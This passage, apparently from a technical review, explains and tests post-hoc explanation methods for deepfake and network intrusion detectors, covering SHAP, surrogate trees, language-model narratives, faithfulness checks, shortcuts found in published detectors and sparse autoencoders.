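Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties. First, the values and the starting score add up to the detector's score. Second, a part that is absent from the input gets zero. Third, if the detector changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other parts are visible, that part's value does not fall. They also show that LIME produces Shapley values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way, and they call this method Kernel SHAP.

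LIME's coefficients depend heavily on how it weights the four versions of the photograph. If it counts them all equally, the coefficients are also 0.55 and 0.25, but its formula misses every score by 0.075, a sign that the regions interact. If it gives nearly all the weight to versions close to the original, the coefficients approach 0.7 and 0.4. Those are the drops in the score when only one region is removed from the full photograph, which is probably what a person disputing the flag wants to know.

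Although the formula is unique, its result depends on how the analyst divides the photograph into regions. Suppose the analyst splits the jaw line into a left and a right half, and either half affects the score as much as the two together. The formula now gives 0.6 to the mouth and 0.1 to each half. The mouth has gained 0.05 and the jaw line has lost 0.05 in total, although the detector and the photograph are the same. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect for any feature that duplicates another, and note that two audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures.

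The analyst must also decide what to put in place of a hidden region. Filling it with something plausible given the rest of the face requires a second model, whose guesses then affect the explanation. Inserting grey or a patch from an unrelated photograph is simpler, but it produces faces unlike any in the training data, and the detector's scores for them may have little to do with how it treats ordinary photographs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the first approach, but Kernel SHAP usually uses the second because it treats the parts of the input as independent.

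Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because each additional region doubles the number of combinations. Twenty regions have 1,048,576, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them. These estimates can still be informative. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* (2025), a review of explainable deepfake detection, cites a study that used SHAP to show that audio detectors relied on intervals without speech.

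### Surrogate trees

A surrogate model imitates the detector across many inputs, so it can suggest general rules that explanations of single photographs can't. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the basic method. The developer runs the trained detector on a set of inputs, replaces their true labels with the detector's labels, and trains a decision tree on the result. The developer then uses the tree to explain the decisions, which the detector still makes.

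An early version is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented in the 1990s. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, where few training examples remain. TREPAN instead invents new examples that satisfy all the earlier questions on that branch, and asks the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. To decide which branch to extend next, it calculates

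priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at that point and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. A branch with 30% of the inputs and 80% agreement has a priority of 0.06. It comes before a branch with 5% of the inputs and 50% agreement, whose priority is 0.025.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets, using networks with a single layer of at most 40 hidden units. Trees with no more than 15 questions matched the networks' predictions on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also more accurate than trees trained directly on the data. For heart disease, accuracy was 84.5% for the network, 81.8% for the TREPAN tree and 71.0% for the tree trained directly on the data.

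These datasets had between 13 and 64 features. A surrogate tree for the example detector would need a few named measurements, such as the sharpness of the mouth, the brightness of each cheek and the strength of the compression. Suppose the tree first checks whether compression is strong, and nearly always labels strongly compressed pictures "forged". This gives the developer useful information about which pictures the detector flags, but the detector may not respond to compression at all. If the forged pictures in the sample were both heavily compressed and blurred around the mouth, a tree could use either measurement to imitate the detector's labels.

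A surrogate tree therefore describes how the chosen measurements relate to the final labels, but not the steps in between. Because it is trained to reproduce those labels, it also depends on the threshold. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer has to train a new tree, but a Grad-CAM map of z stays the same.

This method suits intrusion detectors better because their input features often already have names. But the examples TREPAN generates need checking. It draws each feature's value separately, so it can create a connection that sent 40,000 bytes in zero packets. The detector still labels this example, and the label helps determine the tree.

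### Turning a heat map into a narrative

Users still have to work out what heat maps and trees mean. *From Black Boxes to Glass Boxes* describes a move towards written explanations, such as "the skin on the cheek looks too smooth". A journalist can understand that at once, but it is less clear whether the observation comes from the detector that flagged the picture, which may not represent skin or smoothness in words.

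Tariq, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *From Prediction to Explanation*, built a system called DF-P2E that has three stages. In simplified notation, it computes

s = f(x), with heat map M

caption = g(x, M)

narrative = h(caption, x, M)

The detector scores the picture, and Grad-CAM produces a heat map. An image-captioning model receives the picture and the heat map and writes a short caption. A language model expands the caption for a particular audience, such as journalists or forensic analysts, and can answer follow-up questions. The developers trained the captioning model on everyday pictures and on heat maps with notes from people who had marked visible faults, such as warped edges around the eyes.

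Suppose the narrative reads, "This image is probably forged because the mouth is blurred." The verdict comes from the detector's score. The mouth may come from the heat map, which is partly derived from the detector's calculations. The blur comes from the captioning model, which was trained on people's notes about faults and analyses the photograph itself. The heat map cannot distinguish a blurred mouth from a sharp one with the wrong colour. The word "because" is also unsupported, since no component checked whether the blur affected the score.

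Tariq and colleagues say that the narrative can include the type of manipulation and the level of confidence. The detector only separates real from fake, so it can't be what identifies the picture as a face swap. In their formulas, the language model does not receive the detector's score. If the deployed system passes the score along, a stated confidence of 91% could be a copy of the detector's output. Otherwise it is the language model's guess. An assessor should ask to see the exact input to each stage.

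They computed the heat maps for CLIP-large, a transformer, and say they used its final convolutional layer. Transformers of this kind normally have a convolutional layer only at the very beginning, so it is unclear which part of the network the maps represent. The exact sum that makes Grad-CAM readable in the example detector doesn't automatically apply to CLIP-large.

Six non-experts rated the explanations, giving average scores of 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4 each for clarity and for how well the explanation conveyed the reasoning. They could judge whether the text was clear, but not whether it matched the detector's reasons. One participant praised the analysis of "altered features, like the yellow eyes (from GradCAM)". The yellow may well have been the colour of the heat map, in which case the participant mistook it for part of the forgery.

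Tariq and colleagues present DF-P2E as an alternative to adding explanations afterwards, because it produces them as part of its normal operation. By the definition used here, its explanations are still post-hoc, because the detector calculates its score first and the other stages are then used to explain it. Tariq and colleagues also warn that Grad-CAM may not reflect the network faithfully and that the language model may generate plausible but unfounded details.

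### Explaining a verdict already reached

Dragar, Peer and colleagues (2026) describe a system with an even narrower connection between detector and text in *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection*, a paper for a November 2026 workshop. Two image networks each score the picture. The system combines their scores, compares the result with a threshold of 0.36 and passes on a single word, real or fake. Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that can process images, then receives the picture and one of two instructions. If the verdict is fake, the model must describe visible inconsistencies or signs of synthesis. If it is real, the model must describe details that support authenticity. For fake verdicts, a second copy of the model shortens the text for non-experts without seeing the picture.

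The decision and the explanation are kept separate for a practical reason. When Dragar and colleagues asked one language model to do both, it missed 44.8% of the fakes in a sample of 2,000 images and tended to give generic accounts of why a picture looked real. The separate detector was much more accurate, with a macro F1 score of 0.97 against the language model's 0.77. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for both classes.

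However, the text can contain almost nothing about how the detector reached its verdict, because the language model receives only the detector's choice between two labels. Suppose one detector flags a picture because of the mouth and another flags it because of the compression. With the same settings, the language model would write the same explanation for both. It would also write the same explanation whether the score was 0.37 or 0.99. Dragar and colleagues acknowledge that if the verdict is wrong, the model produces evidence for the wrong class.

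The language model is also trained to describe the picture. Dragar and colleagues built the system for a competition, and *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) explains how the organisers created the fakes from written editing instructions and checked that each intended change was visible. The competition supplies a reference explanation for every training image. Dragar and colleagues first trained the language model to reproduce these references. They then had it write eight explanations per prompt and rewarded those closest in meaning to the reference. A perfect score would mean that the text matched the reference description of the picture, regardless of which cues the detector had used.

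The system ranked first in the competition for how similar its detailed explanations were to the references, and seventh overall. In a later evaluation that compared the specific evidence in the texts with the evidence in the references, it scored 0.30 out of 1. This score may be a little harsh, since each picture has only one reference and another explanation could also be right. Still, text that resembles an expert's report can evidently miss much of the evidence in that report. *XPlainVerse* (2026), which introduces the competition's dataset, similarly warns that the written reasoning of deepfake detectors is often only weakly connected to visible faults.

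An examiner can still use such a text as a list of things to check. If it mentions an earring that merges into the hair, the examiner can look for the earring, and a real fault there is evidence of forgery regardless of what the detector did. Someone who wants to know why the detector flagged the picture needs a system that passes more than a label to the language model. Dragar and colleagues mention IFDL-VLM, which supplies visual features enhanced with a mask of the suspected area, and M2F2-Det, which uses its detection features for both the score and the explanation. Their texts could reflect more of the detector's computation, although the language model might still describe whatever looks odd in the picture without using that information.

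## Measuring whether the explanation matches the detector

A faithful explanation reflects what the detector computes. Nobody has the correct explanation for a network like the example detector, so an assessor can't check faithfulness by comparing against it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes this point about heat maps in general. The available tests are therefore indirect, and they are better at exposing a bad explanation than at confirming a good one.

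The fidelity, removal and stability tests are a sensible place to start because they only require running the detector and the explanation method. Randomising the weights requires access to the parameters, and planting a shortcut requires training another network.

### Fidelity when alerts are rare

Fidelity applies to surrogate models, and its simplest form is

fidelity = inputs that get the same label from both models / all inputs

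Suppose an intrusion detector checks 10,000 connections and flags 100. A surrogate tree flags 70, including 60 of the detector's 100. The tree misses 40 alerts and adds 10, so the two models agree on 9,950 of the 10,000 connections, a fidelity of 99.5%. A surrogate that never flagged anything would score 99%. But the tree reproduces only 60% of the alerts, which are the decisions people want explained.

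The assessor should therefore also measure agreement on the alerts alone. The tree's recall, the share of the detector's alerts that it reproduces, is 60 / 100. Its precision, the share of its own flags that match the detector's, is 60 / 70, or about 86%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × 60 / (100 + 70) = 0.71

Even an F1 score can hide the problem. The same formula gives 0.997 for the normal connections. The plain average of the two classes is 0.85, and the average weighted by class size is 0.99. A seller reporting an F1 of 0.99 and a critic reporting 0.71 could both be describing this tree correctly, so the assessor has to ask which class the figure covers or how the classes were averaged.

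Some detectors output an anomaly score and leave the threshold to the operator. For these, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, measure fidelity with R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − m)²

Here f is the detector's score for an input, g is the surrogate's, and m is the average of the detector's scores. The result is 1 if the surrogate matches the detector perfectly, 0 if it gives every input the score m, and negative if it does worse than that.

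### How Trustee extracts a tree

Jacobs and colleagues built a program called Trustee to help network operators find shortcuts in their detectors. It extracts a surrogate tree, as TREPAN does, but from real data only. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, it works as follows:

1. Run the detector on its training data and replace the true labels with the detector's outputs.
2. Draw a random 30% of the data, train a tree on part of that sample and test it on the rest. Add the inputs that the tree got wrong to the data again, with the detector's labels, so that later trees see them more often. Do this 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
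3. Prune that tree to the ten branches that handle the most inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, and output the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues left it out and ran Trustee 50 times on one detector, a few of the trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of inputs.

Trustee does not always produce a usable decision tree. *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) applied it to four deep-learning intrusion detectors, using recorded traffic from an attack by Mirai, malware that takes over household devices such as cameras.

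| Detector | R² of the full tree | R² after pruning to ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 |

Kitsune's full tree had 133,377 nodes, and pruning cut it to 37 with little loss. The pruned trees for ENIDrift and HorusEye had only one node each. A one-node tree has no splits, so it gives every input the same score, which explains the R² of about 0. The study warns practitioners not to rely on trees with low fidelity, so operators should ignore its list of the three most prominent features in HorusEye's tree.

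Fidelity also depends on the sample. Jacobs and colleagues reported an R² of 0.99 for Kitsune on the same Mirai recording, and 0.94 after pruning the tree to three branches. The later study got 0.697 with three branches. Jacobs and colleagues used a subset with equal numbers of normal and attack packets, which may account for some of the difference. A buyer who sees only the higher figure would greatly overestimate how closely the tree matches the detector on ordinary traffic.

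### A perfect imitation with the wrong rule

High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, as one of Jacobs and colleagues' cases shows. They examined a published convolutional network that uses 784 bytes of each recorded session to decide whether the traffic went through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel. Trustee reduced this network to a tree with three questions, and the tree matched the network's label on every test case.

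The tree first split the recordings by whether byte 49 was 17 or less. Jacobs and colleagues found that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked a header that all the other recordings had, which shifted the position of every later byte. Byte 49 was usually a protocol code of 6 or 17 in the VPN recordings, and part of a machine's hardware address in the others. The tree's first split was therefore a shortcut that had nothing to do with VPNs.

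Jacobs and colleagues tested whether the network relied on the tree's three bytes by changing those bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble the other class. If the network had followed the tree, it would have misclassified every VPN recording. Its F1 score stayed at 0.955, so it was not following the tree.

They then altered longer stretches. The score fell to 0.856 when they changed bytes 32 to 63, to 0.734 when they changed the first 64, and to 0.398 when they changed the first 128, at which point the network did about as well as a coin flip. It had been relying on the recording format, as the tree suggested, but many bytes revealed the format and the network did not need those three. The tree helped the researchers find a real fault, but it misrepresented how the network used the format.

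### Removing the features ranked highest

What Jacobs and colleagues did to the three bytes is a version of the removal test, which works for feature attributions as well as surrogates. If an explanation says that certain features mattered most, deleting them should change the score. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, define

DA_k(x) = f(x with its k highest-ranked features set to 0)

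where f is the network's score for the label it originally gave. (DA stands for "descriptive accuracy".) They calculate this for increasing values of k. The faster the score falls, the better the explanation.

The example detector gave the photograph a score of 0.77, and a heat map ranks the mouth and jaw highest. If greying out those regions lowers the score to 0.30, the map passes the test for this photograph. If the score is still 0.74, either the map fails or some other region contains the same evidence. The assessor should also grey out randomly chosen regions of the same total size. If that lowers the score to 0.30 too, the detector is probably reacting to the grey.

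Warnecke and colleagues ran the test on four deep networks that they rebuilt from published designs. Two of them detect Android malware, one from features such as requested permissions and the other from the program's raw instructions. The third detects malicious PDF files and the fourth finds vulnerabilities in source code. They compared six explanation methods:

- LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only need the network's outputs. LEMNA, which its developers designed for security, fits a mixture of several linear formulas where LIME fits one.
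- Plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use the network's internals. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one. LRP passes the score backwards through the layers and keeps the total constant.

The table gives averages over the four networks. The removal column is the area under the curve of scores as features are removed, so lower is better. For the stability column, explained below, higher is better.

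| Method | Removal | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 |

The differences were largest for the network that reads raw instructions. Integrated gradients and LRP had areas of about 0.50, while the other four methods ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. An analyst could delete the instructions that SHAP or LEMNA ranked highest and the network's output would hardly change. Some of these programs have more than 500,000 instructions, and Warnecke and colleagues gave LIME and LEMNA only 500 altered copies to learn from, so this was a hard case for those two methods.

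An explanation can do well on this test and still be useless to an analyst because it marks too many features as relevant. For one malicious app, LRP gave notable relevance to 14 instructions and LEMNA to 2,048. Warnecke and colleagues therefore also measure sparsity, or how many relevance values are close to zero.

Methods that alter the input sometimes return no explanation. For one harmless app, SHAP gave every feature a value of zero. These methods learn from altered copies that the detector labels differently from the original, and deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that a method might work if 5% of the copies changed label, but only 31% of the harmless apps reached that level. This is a serious gap for an investigator who wants to know why a detector missed an attack, since the detector labelled that input harmless too.

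#### Retraining after removal

Setting features to zero creates unnatural inputs. One way to avoid this is to train a new network without those features. Arreche and Abdallah (2025) did this in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* for integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLift, a method similar to LRP that measures relevance against a reference input. On three network traffic datasets, they removed the features that each method ranked highest overall.

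Removing the features chosen by LRP or integrated gradients lowered accuracy from about 0.7 to 0.3 on the RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 dataset. On CICIDS-2017, removing LRP's top features left accuracy unchanged or raised it. The researchers suggest that all the features contributed about equally, or that relationships among the remaining features kept accuracy up.

If the second suggestion is right, the result is weak evidence about LRP. A retrained network can learn to use the remaining features, so steady accuracy may only mean that they can substitute for the removed ones. Jacobs and colleagues saw this with nPrintML, an intrusion detector that treats 4,480 individual bits of the traffic as features. They repeatedly removed the features that seemed most important and retrained the detector, until only one packet field was left. The F1 score was still 0.990, down from 0.999, even though the original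 detector may well have relied heavily on the removed bits.

The version without retraining is therefore the right one for an assessor who wants to know what this particular detector does, despite the unnatural inputs. Retraining is more useful to a developer who suspects the dataset is full of shortcuts. Neither version deals fully with backup evidence, as the VPN network's unchanged score showed. Removing related features together, such as all the bytes of a header, is a sensible precaution.

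Arreche and Abdallah also ran a gentler test, in which they left the network unchanged, moved its two highest-ranked features through their range in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the predicted class changed. The results depended on the type of traffic. On CICIDS-2017, moving LRP's top two features changed the prediction for 97% of denial-of-service attacks but for none of the port scans. On the older NSL-KDD dataset, no method exceeded 46% for any class.

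They attribute the failures partly to using only two features, which they did because of memory problems. They also argue that methods with access to the parameters always give valid explanations, so a failure probably indicates a fault in the network. That argument is hard to accept, because access to the parameters guarantees only that a method can calculate something from them. The test was supposed to determine whether the result identifies the features that drive the decision.

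### Stability across runs

An analyst who explains the same alert twice should get the same answer. To measure this, Warnecke and colleagues compare the sets T₁ and T₂ of the k highest-ranked features from two runs:

stability = number of features in both T₁ and T₂ / k

If the top-ten lists from two runs share only four features, the stability is 0.4. The scores are averages over three runs and use the top ten features, or the top 50 for the network that reads raw instructions. Integrated gradients, LRP and plain gradients always scored 1.000 because they repeat the same fixed calculation. The three methods that use random copies never exceeded 0.5. On the raw instructions, LIME scored 0.040, LEMNA 0.016 and SHAP 0.007, so two lists of 50 instructions typically shared two or fewer.

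For a single connection, Arreche and Abdallah's three methods also gave the same features every time. Their overall rankings, which combine many connections, were less stable. The share of the top 20 features that appeared in all three runs was 0.55 to 0.65 on CICIDS-2017 and 0.65 for every method on NSL-KDD. The scores aren't directly comparable across the datasets because CICIDS-2017 has 78 features and NSL-KDD has 41. Three random lists would score about 0.07 on the first and 0.24 on the second, so 0.65 is a stronger result on CICIDS-2017.

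Stability is also the easiest test for a bad explanation to pass. A heat map that always highlights the centre of the picture would score 1.000. In the 2024 study of deep intrusion detectors, Trustee's trees for HorusEye had a stability of 1.000, although the full tree imitated HorusEye less accurately than a constant prediction would have. Low stability is more informative than high stability, because an analyst who gets a different list on each run can't tell which one to believe.

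#### Disagreement between methods

Two stable methods can also give different explanations. Warnecke and colleagues found that the top features from their six methods differed considerably, and for the network that finds vulnerabilities in source code, each method produced a different top ten. In one snippet, LRP marked two variables as evidence for a vulnerability, while LIME marked them as evidence against it.

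*Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* measured agreement between Trustee and SHAP. It took a path through Trustee's tree, ran SHAP on the connections that followed it, and calculated the share of the path's features that were also among SHAP's top features. The average was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. These scores don't show which method was wrong. HorusEye had the highest agreement, but its tree's fidelity was too low for the tree to be trusted.

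An outsider who can't get the detector's parameters might train an imitation of it and explain the imitation instead. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with two of their networks, applying LRP to imitations with one to three hidden layers. About 70% of the top ten features matched those of the original for the Android detector that reads permissions, and about 55% for the PDF detector. They consider this a good alternative to methods that only use the outputs. But for any one alert, three or more of the imitation's top ten features could be missing from the original's top ten, so a court might reasonably want an explanation of the original detector.

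### Randomising the weights

Some heat maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects in the picture, which a program can do without using anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the weight-randomisation test to detect this fault. The assessor makes a heat map, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and makes another map of the same picture. The randomised network can't distinguish real faces from forged ones, so if the two maps are nearly the same, the first can't have shown what the trained network learned.

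Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has only two weights:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

For a linear detector with two inputs, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the explanation. In a deep network, the assessor can randomise all the weights at once, randomise the layers one after another starting from the last, or randomise only one layer. The last two methods help to show which layers the explanation depends on.

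One way to compare the maps is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of regions and d is the difference between a region's ranks in the two maps. Suppose the trained network's map ranks four regions as mouth, jaw, eyes, background, and the random network's map ranks them as mouth, jaw, background, eyes. Two regions have moved by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. That is a clear failure. A correlation near 0 is a pass.

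*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) gives an example of a pass, using integrated gradients on a well-known image network. The correlation fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized, and it stayed there as the other layers were randomized too. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did worse in the original study, where Adebayo and colleagues observed that the output of these two methods did not depend on the network's parameters, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

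Adebayo and colleagues propose a companion test in which the assessor trains a second network on the same pictures, but with the "real" and "forged" labels shuffled. This network can't learn the signs of forgery, so its heat maps should differ from the original network's.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that the result of a weight-randomisation test depends on the pictures used. When a photograph contains one large object, the strongest signals may come from that object whatever the weights are, so a map could highlight it both before and after randomisation. The study therefore used pictures constructed to contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this modified test, and the study found no reason in these tests to prefer one to the other.

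This objection is highly relevant to the example detector because its input is always a single, centered face. In a Grad-CAM map, positions with strong features tend to get large positive or negative values under any weights, and in a face crop those positions may often be the eyes and mouth. An assessor who sees similar maps should repeat the test on pictures that place a real face beside a forged one before rejecting the method.

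A pass does not mean much by itself either, because a program that drew a new random map every time would have a correlation near 0 and would pass. It would fail the stability test, which is one reason to run both.

### Planting a known shortcut

None of the tests so far compares the explanation with a known correct answer. An assessor can create one by training a network to use a known cue. For the example detector, the assessor would add the pale corner square from earlier to every forged face in the training set and to none of the genuine ones.

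Before testing any explanation, the assessor has to confirm that the network has learned the shortcut, for example by adding the square to genuine faces and counting how many become "forged". If most do, a good explanation of those flags should point to the square. A simple measure is

share = attribution inside the square / attribution over the whole picture

with minus signs ignored. A square of 8 by 8 pixels covers about 0.13% of the picture, so an explanation that spread its attribution evenly would have a share of 0.0013. A share of 0.4 would be a clear success. If the share is 0.002 and most of the attribution is on the mouth, the explanation has failed, however plausible a forged mouth may sound.

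Attribution methods can do well on easy versions of this test, where the cue is clearly visible or already has a name and the researchers know where to look. In the two-object pictures, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label. Arreche and Abdallah trained a model to rely on one known traffic feature, and all three of their methods ranked that feature first.

An assessor of a real detector usually doesn't know which spurious cues it might rely on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that demonstrably relied on planted cues, then examined whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who did not know what it was. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods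 also sometimes pointed to a cue in networks that did not use it.

This suggests two additions to the test. The assessor should plant a cue that has no location, such as strong compression, and show the square to a second network that never learned it. If the explanation for the second network also highlights the square, it reflects unusual pixels rather than what the network uses to decide.

All of this concerns honest mistakes, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that somebody can also build a model to yield misleading explanations.

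### Shortcuts in published detectors

Despite these weaknesses, explanations have helped researchers find serious faults in published detectors. The most convincing cases are those where researchers used an explanation as a hint and then tested the detector directly.

Jacobs and colleagues examined a random forest that detected Heartbleed attacks almost perfectly. These attacks exploit a bug in encryption software to make a server send back private data from its memory. Trustee's pruned tree recognised every attack by the size of the server's largest packet. When the researchers removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. In the recordings, they found that the attacker had never closed the connection between requests, which inflated both measurements.

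They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each successful request, and the forest missed all of them. The new attacks had packets of about the same size as the old ones, so a detector that followed the tree's first split should have caught them. As with the VPN network, the explanation helped find a real fault but was wrong about how the detector worked.

For nPrintML, the tree separated harmless traffic from attacks using single bits of the packets' time-to-live value, a counter that starts at a fixed number and drops by one at each router. The dataset's creators had launched the attacks from outside the network and generated the harmless traffic inside it, so the counter revealed where a packet came from. Jacobs and colleagues tested nPrintML on traffic from their university's campus, labelled using alerts from a conventional intrusion detector. nPrintML's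 average F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

Kitsune's tree relied mainly on the number of packets in a given period. In the Mirai recording, the infected devices sent about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the attack packets, Kitsune's anomaly scores fell into the range of its scores for harmless traffic. Of the four cases, this was the only one in which changing the feature named in the tree had the predicted effect.

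Warnecke and colleagues found questionable features in all four of the networks they studied. The PDF detector depended heavily on whether a file contained JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. That is a sensible clue, but an attacker could avoid it. The detector also used the number of page boxes in US letter size, which has no obvious link to malware. The vulnerability finder gave weight to semicolons and brackets. More encouragingly, the instructions highlighted for one family of Android malware came from the routine that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

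These cases do not show how common such faults are. Jacobs and colleagues could only examine detectors whose code and data were public, and they say their handful of cases does not represent the field. They also warn that a tree without suspicious questions doesn't show that a detector is reliable, because the tree may leave out such questions even if the detector relies on them. One confirmed shortcut, however, is enough to show that a detector is unreliable.

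### A limit that no test removes

An attribution that passes every test may still not answer the analyst's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others', that model's attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The results also require the models to come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

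Under these assumptions, the attributions can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score.

Suppose a detector scores connections only by the number of bytes sent, giving 0.1 for none and 0.9 for 40,000. Completeness requires the attribution for 40,000 bytes to be 0.8, the difference between those scores. One such detector's score may rise steadily up to 40,000 bytes, while another's may peak at 0.95 for 30,000 bytes and be falling by 40,000. Sending slightly fewer than 40,000 bytes would lower the first detector's score and raise the second's, but the attribution is 0.8 for both.

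The theorems show that completeness and linearity, which are often given as reasons to trust SHAP and integrated gradients, don't guarantee a correct answer to this kind of question, though some explanations may still be right. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To test a claim that the detector would have passed the connection at 35,000 bytes, the analyst can set the byte count to 35,000, keep everything else the same and check the new score.

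## Examining the detector's internal features

The surrogate tree matched the VPN network's label on every test case but followed a different rule. An assessor who has the parameters can avoid this problem by studying the network itself. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

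Examining the example detector's 2,048 final features one at a time often fails to show what each responds to, because a network has to represent more things than it has units. A single unit may respond to blurred mouths, curly hair and picture frames, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many units.

### Directions in activation space

The example detector produces 2,048 numbers, called activations, at each of the 49 positions in its final grid. The activations at each position mark a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of 2,048 numbers that gives the relative change in each activation. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent each concept, such as "blurred mouth", as a direction. The main evidence is that a weighted sum of a network's activations is often enough to detect a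 concept.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that each concept needs two directions. The encoding direction is the change the concept causes in the activations. The decoding direction is the set of weights used to measure how much of the concept is present.

Suppose there are only two activations. Blur raises the first one and leaves the second alone, so its encoding direction is (1, 0). Compression raises both equally, so its direction is (1, 1). A mouth with a blur of 2 and a compression of 3 produces

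2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3)

The first activation depends on both causes. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 2, the correct amount of blur. The decoding direction for blur is therefore (1, −1), even though blur doesn't affect the second activation.

The difference matters in an intervention, where an analyst changes an internal feature, runs the rest of the network and observes the score. To remove the blur, the analyst subtracts 2 × (1, 0), which leaves (3, 3), a compression of 3 and no blur. Subtracting the decoding direction once also removes the blur, but it leaves (4, 4), which raises the compression from 3 to 4. If the score then changed, the analyst couldn't tell whether removing the blur or raising the compression was responsible.

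In the example detector, only an average and a weighted sum follow the final grid, so anyone can calculate the effect of an intervention on that grid by hand. If each unit of blur adds 0.4 to z, removing 2 units from all 49 positions lowers z from 1.2 to 0.4 and the score from 0.77 to 0.60. To find the effect of a change to an earlier layer, the analyst has to run the remaining layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

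The developers of a concept bottleneck choose its concepts before training, but an analyst with a finished network has to find the directions first. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that converts the activations into a list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, use the loss

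L = ‖x − g(f(x))‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

Here x is the list of activations, f(x) is the list of features and g(f(x)) is the rebuilt version of x. The first term is the sum of the squared errors in the rebuilt activations. The second is λ times the sum of the features' sizes, which penalizes using many features at once. If the squared error is 0.04 and the only active features have values of 2 and 3, the loss with Sahoo and Junkin's λ of 0.001 is 0.04 + 0.001 × (2 + 3) = 0.045.

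This formula does not require a feature to correspond to anything people would recognise. Researchers hope that a feature active for only a few pictures will be easier to name than a unit active for most pictures.

### Searching a forgery detector for sparse features

Sahoo and Junkin built their detector from the image-processing part of Qwen2-VL-2B, a model of two billion parameters that handles pictures and text, and added a real-or-fake classifier. They worked with 250 real and 250 fake faces and trained the detector only lightly. It was almost perfectly accurate on its training pictures, and they put no emphasis on its accuracy on others. It is therefore more of a laboratory specimen than a detector that anyone would use. Their method had four steps:

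1. Choose five layers, from early to late, and record their activations for all 500 pictures.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder for each layer, with one feature for every eight activations, up to a maximum of 16,384.
3. Take ten faces and add four artificial faults to them, each at eight strengths. The faults were a warped face, mismatched lighting, a blurred face edge and a mismatched skin colour.
4. Measure how the activations change as each fault gets stronger.

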